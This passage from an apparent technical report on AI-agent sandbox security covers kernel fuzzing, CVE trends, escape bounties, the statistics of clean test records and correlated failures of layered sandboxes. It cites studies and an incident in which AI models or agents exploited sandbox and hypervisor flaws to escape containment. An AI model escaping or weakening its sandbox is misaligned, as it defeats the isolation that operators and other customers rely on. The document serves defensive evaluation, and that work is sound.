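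The remaining disagreement is about how many serious harms a policy can rule out. Moon and Varshney argue that the worst failures, such as stealing a model's weights or destroying files, all require an agent to cross a boundary that software can control. This is a good argument for proof when the operator can forbid the action entirely. An agent that processes invoices never needs to send model weights anywhere, so a policy can forbid that without interfering with its work. But the agent does need to make payments, and it can use the same call to pay a supplier or a thief.

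## What does testing show about sandboxes in use?

No sandbox that AI companies use to run Linux programs has a complete proof of isolation, so operators judge sandboxes mainly by what happens when people and programs try to break them. Some results are stronger evidence than others. A kernel fault may be useless to an attacker, or someone may have turned it into a working attack in a laboratory or used it against real victims. Counts of published flaws mostly cover faults of the first kind.

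### Fuzzing the kernel

The largest continuous test of Linux is syzbot, a Google service that builds new versions of the kernel, fuzzes them and reports the faults. Its fuzzer, syzkaller, generates a short sequence of system calls, runs it and records which parts of the kernel's code ran. If a sequence reaches new code, syzkaller keeps it and tries variations, so its inputs gradually reach further into the kernel than random ones would. According to *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs to Linux's mailing lists since 2017.

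The same team has recently improved its fuzzing of KVM. A guest that executes random instructions tends to break before testing much, so the team put a fixed library inside the guest and made the fuzzer vary the commands the library carries out. This lets the fuzzer test features such as virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. The team also began fuzzing Linux's Rust code, which led to eight findings in two Android drivers. One of these drivers was Binder, for which the Lean proof described earlier covers only the code that decodes messages.

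A fuzzer needs some sign that a run has gone wrong. syzkaller relies on crashes, hangs and warnings from checks built into the kernel, which detect errors such as the use of freed memory. If `map` lacked its ownership check, nothing would crash when process A mapped process B's frame, so syzkaller could make that call without reporting the bug. KIT, the tool that compares pairs of runs, can find leaks that cause no crash, but its users have to write a partial specification first.

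### More flaws found

A CVE is a numbered entry in a public list of vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that a kernel bug can receive a CVE if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability in any way, so the count is very broad. In July 2026, Linux's developers published 432 CVEs in two days.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, charted the CVEs fixed in each release. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, Linux 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 per release. The count passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* cites the same chart but puts the count for 7.2 at nearly 2,000.

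Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, credited the rise in the chart to better tools for finding bugs, so it does not show that Linux has become three times as buggy. He added that release 5.15, from 2021, introduced the most CVEs. Most of the new tools use language models. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day by April 2026, most of them correct, up from two or three a week two years earlier. *VEGA* (Yuan Tan, 2026) reports that one AI auditing tool had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs since February.

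Checking whether an attacker could exploit each of these bugs takes much longer than listing them. Alsawaf (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, used several Claude models to sort the 481 kernel CVEs published in the first 23 days of July. The models dismissed 214 based on their descriptions and another 204 after reading the fixes. They analyzed the remaining 63 in depth, then tried to refute the findings for the 27 that still looked serious. Nine reached the final list, and Alsawaf judged that none was an emergency for Linux users in general. One of them could let a guest take over its host on certain AMD servers, which is urgent for anyone who runs untrusted guests there.

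The whole analysis cost about $192. A low ranking in it is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless. For example, the models set aside Januscape, a KVM flaw, because Linux already had a fix. That is reasonable advice for operators who have installed the fix, but Januscape was among the most serious flaws of the year for everyone else.

Attackers are also getting faster. In the slides *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman gives the mean time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and −7 days in 2026. The negative figure presumably means exploitation typically began before a fix or an announcement. The slides give no source for these numbers and do not limit them to Linux.

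### Flaws that someone exploited

Bounty programmes give better evidence about exploitation. In kernelCTF, which Google (2023) launched with a maximum of $133,337 per submission, researchers attack kernels that Google runs. Only someone who has broken in can read a secret value called the flag, so submitting it proves that the attack worked. Google pays only for the first exploit of a flaw on each target. It adds a bonus if the exploit works in 90% of runs, and another if it works without a feature that lets unprivileged users create namespaces. Disabling that feature exposes less of the kernel.

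An earlier version of the programme showed that finding a flaw does little to protect machines until their operators install a fix. Google (2022) received nine submissions in three months and could name three of the flaws publicly. syzkaller had found all three first, and Linux developers had already fixed two of them by the time researchers submitted their exploits.

Google also runs kvmCTF, which rewards attacks that cross from a virtual machine to its host. Participants book time on a guest in Google's laboratory, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape* puts the top reward at $250,000. Google paid that sum in 2026 for Januscape, a flaw that affected KVM on both AMD and Intel processors. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed in Linux for 16 years. Fikar's *Zapscape* describes another KVM flaw,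 present since 2020, that also let a guest take over its host.

The cloud company Vercel runs customers' code and AI agents in Firecracker virtual machines. In an August 2026 contest, it offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break the isolation of these machines. Vercel (2026) required a live demonstration and refused to pay for flaws found only by reading code. The researcher Paulos Yibelo received $50,000, the most available for one report.

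*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) places Yibelo's flaw in the host kernel's network code, which handles traffic from guests. A proof that KVM isolates memory correctly would not have covered this code. Early reports and *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* (Wallen) placed the flaw in KVM, but they are less detailed. Yibelo obtained data from the host's memory through Vercel's production sandboxes, but demonstrated a full takeover of a host only in a private laboratory.

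*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, found that the language models of early 2026 could exploit weaknesses planted in a benchmark covering configuration, privileges, the kernel and the container runtime.

In an outside audit, unlike a contest, a reviewer gets access to a company's designs, and often its code and staff, and gives an opinion about a particular version. An audit can therefore find a bad design that no attacker has reached yet, but it soon goes out of date. For example, NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System predates the Isolation Engine, so it doesn't cover the engine or its proof.

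### What a clean record supports

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 attempts to escape from a sandbox and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

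With any higher failure rate, the evaluator would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no escapes. A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but over 1,000 further attempts the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

This is roughly the worst case consistent with the record, and a best guess would be lower. An evaluator who initially treated every value of p as equally likely would now put the chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 attempts at 1,000/4,001, or about 25%. Even that is high for a sandbox whose failure could expose other customers' data.

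| Independent attempts without an escape | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of an escape in 1,000 more attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Tencent alone runs millions of sandboxes a day, but nearly all of them hold agents doing ordinary work. Agents that never attack the boundary provide almost no evidence about whether it would withstand an attack, so this volume does little to help large operators reach the bottom row.

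### Why the bound is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts in a typical evaluation are not. The 3,000 attempts might consist of 100 tasks that the same model tried 30 times each. If the model always fails a task in the same way, repeating the task adds no information, and the evaluator has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then 3%, thirty times higher.

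Kernel flaws violate the assumption more severely. Whether the sandbox has a flaw that the attacker can exploit stays the same from one attempt to the next. Attempts fail until someone finds the flaw, and afterwards nearly all of them can succeed, as kernelCTF's 90% bonus suggests. KVM had a clean record against Januscape for 16 years, but once the flaw was found, that record was no evidence that a machine without the fix was safe.

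Attackers also choose what to try, so they can study the latest fixes, look for the least-tested code and learn from each failure. A test suite samples from attacks that its designers thought of, and 3,000 attempts spread evenly over a system may include only a few on the part that a good attacker would concentrate on. Participants in the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026 used 39 previously unknown flaws in the first two days (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). On the third day, one team could not get its attack on VMware's ESXi hypervisor working in the time allotted. This shows very little about ESXi, because a real attacker has no time limit.

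Adding testers helps less if they all use the same tools. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The Linux kernel's documentation now includes a warning that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. A hundred teams that use the same model may therefore all miss the same flaws.

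This also undermines an otherwise useful way to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and a second finds 80, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are 80/0.4 = 200 in total. Together the teams have found 140, so 60 remain. If both teams instead use the same model and 70 flaws are on both lists, the same method gives a total of about 114. The teams have found 110, so the estimate is that about 4 remain. But the overlap may be large only because the model is good at finding those 70.

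A sandbox that withstands one AI model may not withstand the next. The jump in kernel CVEs in 2026 shows how quickly a new generation of tools can find flaws that earlier tools had missed for years. *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September experiment in which an AI agent found ways out of virtual machines run with QEMU and KVM but could not complete an escape from Firecracker. Yibelo had probably already found a way out of a Firecracker sandbox by then, because Vercel's contest was due to close on 1 September. The agent's failure applies only to that agent and setup, so an operator cannot assume that a better agent would also fail. Retesting with each new model helps only if the operator does it before giving that model access.

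### Why operators still rely on testing

A test can examine the system that customers use, including its configuration. Yibelo attacked Vercel's production service, so the contest tested the host's network code, the settings and whichever fixes Vercel had installed, without anyone having to list them in advance. Tests can also expose behaviour that a proof's model leaves out, as they did for xv6.

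Testing also needs a much less detailed specification than verification does. Before verifying Linux containers, people would have to decide what one container may learn about another. Vercel's contest only needed a rule for what counted as crossing the boundary. Testing can expose serious flaws even if that rule is incomplete, whereas a proof against an incomplete policy may miss them. A working attack is also easier to act on than a failed proof, because it leaves little doubt that something needs fixing.

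Testing can also be quicker than proof to repeat after a change, because a test suite can usually run on the new version unchanged, while a proof may need repair first. Linux takes in more than 200 commits a day, and an operator may change a sandbox's image or settings every week. Nogikh and colleagues now fuzz proposed changes as developers post them to mailing lists, and aim to report problems before maintainers accept the code.

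Amazon still tests the Nitro Isolation Engine, although it has verified part of the engine. Saidi writes that "Testing remains essential" and explains that tests cover the parts not yet verified. Tests can also reveal when the proof's assumptions are wrong. When Amazon runs the compiled engine on a Graviton5 processor, a Rust compiler bug or a chip fault can make a test fail without affecting the proof.

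Testing cannot establish that no attack exists. High coverage does not change this, because it shows only that lines of code ran, not that they would behave correctly with other values or while other cores run code at the same time. The public record is also incomplete, because it includes only the flaws that people chose to report. Someone who finds an escape from a widely used hypervisor can sell it or keep it secret, so a bounty programme can receive no submissions even when escapes have been found.

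### When layers fail together

Operators often respond to these limits by putting one sandbox inside another. If an attacker has to break both, the chance of an escape is

P(both fail) = P(inner fails) × P(outer fails, given that inner has failed).

Suppose the inner and outer layers each fail against 1% of attackers. Both fail against 0.01%, or 1 attacker in 10,000, only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attacker who breaks the inner layer is exactly as likely as any other to break the outer one.

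For some combinations, the second factor is close to 1. When a bubblewrap sandbox runs inside a Docker container, for example, the same host kernel enforces both layers. The sandbox company E2B describes a related problem in its account of Copy Fail, a 2026 kernel flaw. Containers on one host share the memory in which the kernel keeps file contents, so an attack from one container could affect all the others. E2B runs each sandbox with its own guest kernel and says its sandboxes were not affected. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but its explanation fits the design of virtual machines.

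A guest and host with separate kernels can still fail from the same cause. If both run Linux, a flaw in code they share may exist in both. gVisor avoids this because its kernel was written independently. Both layers may still depend on the same processor, and the same management software may misconfigure both.

Layers can also fail together because the same attacker is good at breaking both. Suppose 1% of attackers are highly capable and break any given layer 90% of the time, while the other 99% break it 0.1% of the time. Assume that for any particular attacker the two layers fail independently. Each layer then fails against

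0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1%

of all attackers, as before. But the share of attackers who break both is

0.01 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.99 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.81%,

which is 81 times higher than the 0.01% expected from multiplying the two rates. The layers need not share any code for this to happen. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, the same models exploited flaws in two separate layers.

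Some layers stop different attacks, as the virtual machine and the proxy did in Red Hat's test. Using both was sensible, but each attack faced only one effective barrier. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would wrongly treat them as backups for each other.

A more realistic test of the outer layer starts with the inner one already broken. kvmCTF, for example, gives participants access to a guest, so they can spend all their time on the hypervisor. The result also depends on who the participants are. In the example with two kinds of attacker, the outer layer fails against 1% of all attackers but against about 81% of those who have broken the inner layer. An evaluation that includes many weak models would give a figure near 1%, but an operator needs the 81% figure to know how much a second layer adds.
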